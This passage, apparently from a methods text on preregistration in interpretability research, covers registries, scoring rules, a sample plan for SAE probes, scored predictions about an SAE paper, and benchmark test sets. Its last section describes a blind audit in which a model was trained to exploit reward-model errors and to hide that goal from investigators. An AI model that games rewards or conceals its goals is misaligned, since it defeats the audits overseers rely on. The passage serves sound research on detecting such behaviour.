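A team that wants readers to rely on its plan should use a public registry, which establishes the plan's date with little effort. If the team fears having its idea taken, it can register the plan privately and set a release date, or publish only the plan's hash. It should then release everything with the paper. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares how language models and vision models represent things, lists the outcome of every preregistered prediction, but ten of its frozen files are still private, so outsiders can't check them.

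A registry can't show whether a team ran the experiment before filing its plan. The best protection is to test on something that did not exist when the team filed, such as a model another company releases later. A team can also ask a colleague to collect the test data and withhold it until the plan is public.

### Run the test once and report every departure

The final plan is usually still vague in places. Li and Sreedhar had predicted that an edit would leave unrelated skills unchanged "within noise", and had to decide at scoring time that this meant within 0.05. They made the decision before computing the verdicts and recorded it, which is the right way to handle a gap. They also wrote a second scoring program for their main experiment, working from the text of the plan, not the first program's code. The two programs had to agree on artificial data before either was run on real results.

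Near misses are the hardest results to report plainly. Li and Sreedhar predicted that a model would keep using "an" before vowels when the training text contained about as much evidence against the rule as for it. They required an accuracy of 0.8 in at least two of three runs to say the rule had survived. The accuracies were 0.76, 0.69 and 0.55, so they recorded a failure. *From Plato to Aristotle* uses a good general policy for such cases: if a clear trend misses its threshold, the paper reports both the failed test and the size of the trend.

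Explanations that come after the results need their own label. Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of Gemma's misses to the measurement locations fixed in their plan, but still counted them as misses. To explain why some models are easier to steer, they also proposed that an intervention should more easily overcome layers that always push toward minus than layers that amplify whichever sign the model has chosen. This is hard to reconcile with their own results, because Llama's most important layer clearly amplifies the chosen sign and Llama had the 93% success rate. A reader who saw "preregistered" in the abstract could easily give this explanation more credit than the evidence supports.

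### A sample plan

Suppose a team thinks SAE latents represent concepts rather than particular words. If so, a probe trained on latents from English texts should also work on texts in other languages. The team has explored this in one model and now wants to test it in another.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exploration | Model A, English and French texts |
| Claim | In model B, which the team has not run, a probe on at most 20 latents recognizes requests for medical advice in Finnish and Korean better than a linear probe on the raw activations |
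| Training data | The same 200 labeled English texts for both probes |
| Metric | Share of 2,000 new Finnish and Korean texts classified correctly; half are requests for medical advice |
| Extra baseline | The latent probe on a partly random SAE |
| Tuning budget | 50 settings per method, compared on 500 other English texts |
| Smallest useful gain | 3 percentage points over the linear probe |
| Validity checks | The linear probe scores at least 90% on new English texts and at most 95% on the test texts; over 100 shuffles of the training labels, each probe averages 45% to 55% |
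| Consequence | Unless the claim is supported, the team stops recommending latent probes for monitoring in several languages |

The team should check that 2,000 texts are enough. Suppose that exploration suggests exactly one of the two probes will be right on 12% of the texts. If the latent probe's gain is d, the standard error of the measured gain is

√((0.12 − d²) / 2,000)

For a gain of 6 points, the standard error is about 0.76 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends 1.5 points in each direction. The whole interval lies above 3 points only if the measured gain is more than about 4.5 points. A latent probe whose true gain is 6 points would pass about 97% of the time, and one whose true gain is only 3 points would pass about 2.5% of the time.

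The team also commits itself to a reading of each result:

| 95% confidence interval for the gain | Verdict | What the team will write |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 3 points | Supported | The latent probe is usefully better in model B |
| Contains 3 points | Inconclusive | The gain may be too small to matter |
| Entirely below 3 points, but not entirely below 0 | Failed | The latent probe offers no useful gain |
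| Entirely below 0 | Failed and reversed | The latent probe is worse |
| Any, if a validity check fails | Unscoreable | This test cannot settle the claim |

Suppose the latent probe scores 84.0% and the linear probe 81.2%. The gain is 2.8 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 4.3. Without a plan, the team would probably report a statistically significant improvement. Under the plan, the team reports the result as inconclusive, along with the 2.8-point gain.

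The plan also needs a clause on replacing the metric, which might read as follows:

> We will replace accuracy only if the linear probe scores above 95% on the test texts, which would leave too little room for a gain. A loss by the latent probe is not a reason to change the metric. The new metric will be the share of requests each probe catches when one in 1,000 other texts causes a false alarm. We will measure it on new texts, with the same threshold of 3 points. A colleague who has not seen the latent probe's score will confirm that the linear probe scored above 95%. We will report the accuracy of both probes either way.

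Under this clause, only the linear probe's score can trigger the change, so the team can't switch metrics just because its own method did badly. If the probe scores above 95%, the team should also tell readers that the probe is probably good enough for ordinary use.

The replacement metric must also be able to produce a bad score. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann wanted to predict how much removing each component would damage a small network, and required a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and measured damage. The paper reports that the planned method, which used the gradient at a single point, gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five networks. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, the method from the saliency-map dispute, with each component's average activation as the baseline. The result equals the measured damage by a mathematical identity, so the new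 correlation, above 0.9995, was all but guaranteed. McCann explains this openly and treats the pass as a check on the arithmetic. The real test was to use one network's values to predict the damage in others, where the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

### How far to trust the early examples

The five 2026 studies whose plans this section has examined most closely, together with McCann's, have nine authors, and four of the six papers have only one. None of the authors lists an affiliation with a major AI developer. Preregistration therefore doesn't require a large budget, but these studies are little evidence of how well it would work in a big laboratory with a product to defend.

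In a one-person project, the same person writes the plan, judges the exceptions and scores the results. For a plan as short as the sample above, an outside reader could do the last two jobs in about an afternoon, and would add more protection than more hashes would.

Agarwal and colleagues met 79% of their scored predictions and Zhu met 50%, but these rates are not comparable because a team can raise its rate by predicting things that are nearly certain. Readers should look at the predictions that had a real chance of failing and ignore the overall rate.

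### Predictions by outsiders

People can also commit to predictions without running a study. On May 5, 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on SAEs, with a probability for each. He expected the paper to show examples of interpretable latents (99%), change the model's behavior by adjusting hand-picked latents (95%), and demonstrate some useful type of task (80%). He thought seven harder achievements were unlikely, including beating a standard fine-tuning method that takes little compute (20%), finding and fixing a harmful behavior present in the SAE's training data (25%), and finding and fixing one absent from that data (5%).

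The paper appeared later that month. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, judged that it had done the first three things and none of the others. He gave the paper 1 − p points for each prediction it met and −p points for each one it missed, where p is the probability he had assigned:

(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) − (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = −0.74

This score is the number of achievements minus the number Casper expected. His probabilities add up to 3.74, and the paper had three, so he was right that it underperformed his expectations, but only slightly. If the seven harder achievements were independent, his probabilities implied a 33% chance that the paper would include none of them.

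The sign of the score also depends on one judgment. In the original list, Casper wrote that fixing a harmful behavior would be "a win", but that it would have to compete with screening the training data to be useful. When he scored the paper, he treated competitiveness as part of the prediction. If he had counted Anthropic's steering experiments as meeting that prediction, the score would have been 4 − 3.74, or +0.26. A commenter asked why those experiments were not a practical task. Casper replied that Anthropic had chosen edits that suited its latents and had not compared them with other methods. His reading is reasonable, because he had introduced the harder predictions by saying that the easier ones would not show that SAEs were competitive. But stating a baseline for each prediction would have removed the doubt.

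Even so, the predictions limited how Casper could criticize the results. If Anthropic had beaten the fine-tuning baseline, he could not easily have dismissed it, because he had listed that result in advance as a possible practical use.

Whether a prediction about "the next paper" comes true depends on how a laboratory divides its work into papers. Setting a deadline avoids this problem. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, the question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* gave researchers another year, until May 26, 2025, to publicly achieve eight of the ten in a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. Three were already done, so researchers needed five of the remaining seven. The question resolved to "no".

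That is weak evidence about SAEs. The person who set the question presumed that researchers had not reached eight of the ten achievements, invited objections for a few days, and published no count, so readers can't tell whether researchers had reached three or seven. A separate question on each achievement, with a named judge, would have been far more informative.

### Private test sets and blind audits

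Researchers can also commit to a metric by submitting their methods to a benchmark with a private test set. MIB, a 2025 benchmark for methods that locate circuits and causal variables in language models, has such a test set and posts scores on a public leaderboard. The organizers choose the metric, so a team can't replace it after a bad result without others noticing.

A private test set still leaks information if a team can submit repeatedly. Suppose 20 versions of a method are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about one point. The highest of the 20 scores will then be nearly two points too high on average. Organizers can limit this by capping the number of submissions and publishing all of them. These steps can't fix a badly chosen metric, and a bad metric on a popular leaderboard may do more harm than one in a single paper.

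In a blind audit, investigators look for a flaw that another team has planted in a model. Anthropic ran one such audit, the hidden-goal exercise that Google DeepMind cites as a proxy task. One team taught a model about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. Reward models grade a language model's answers during training, so a model that exploits their errors gets high grades for bad answers. The team trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and found that it went on to exploit the other five. This validity check showed that the model had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate tricks. The team also trained the model not to admit this goal.

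Four teams then investigated. The three that could see the training data found the hidden goal, and the fourth did not. The team that had planted the goal graded the reports, so the investigators could not change what counted as success.

Since access to the data mattered so much, organizers who want to measure what an interpretability tool adds could give all teams the same access and randomly choose which ones may use the tool. They should also include some models with no planted flaw. Otherwise, investigators know there is something to find, and a method that raises suspicions about every model will look better than it is. A planted flaw can be used only once, because after publication human investigators know the answer and AI investigators may have read about it in training.
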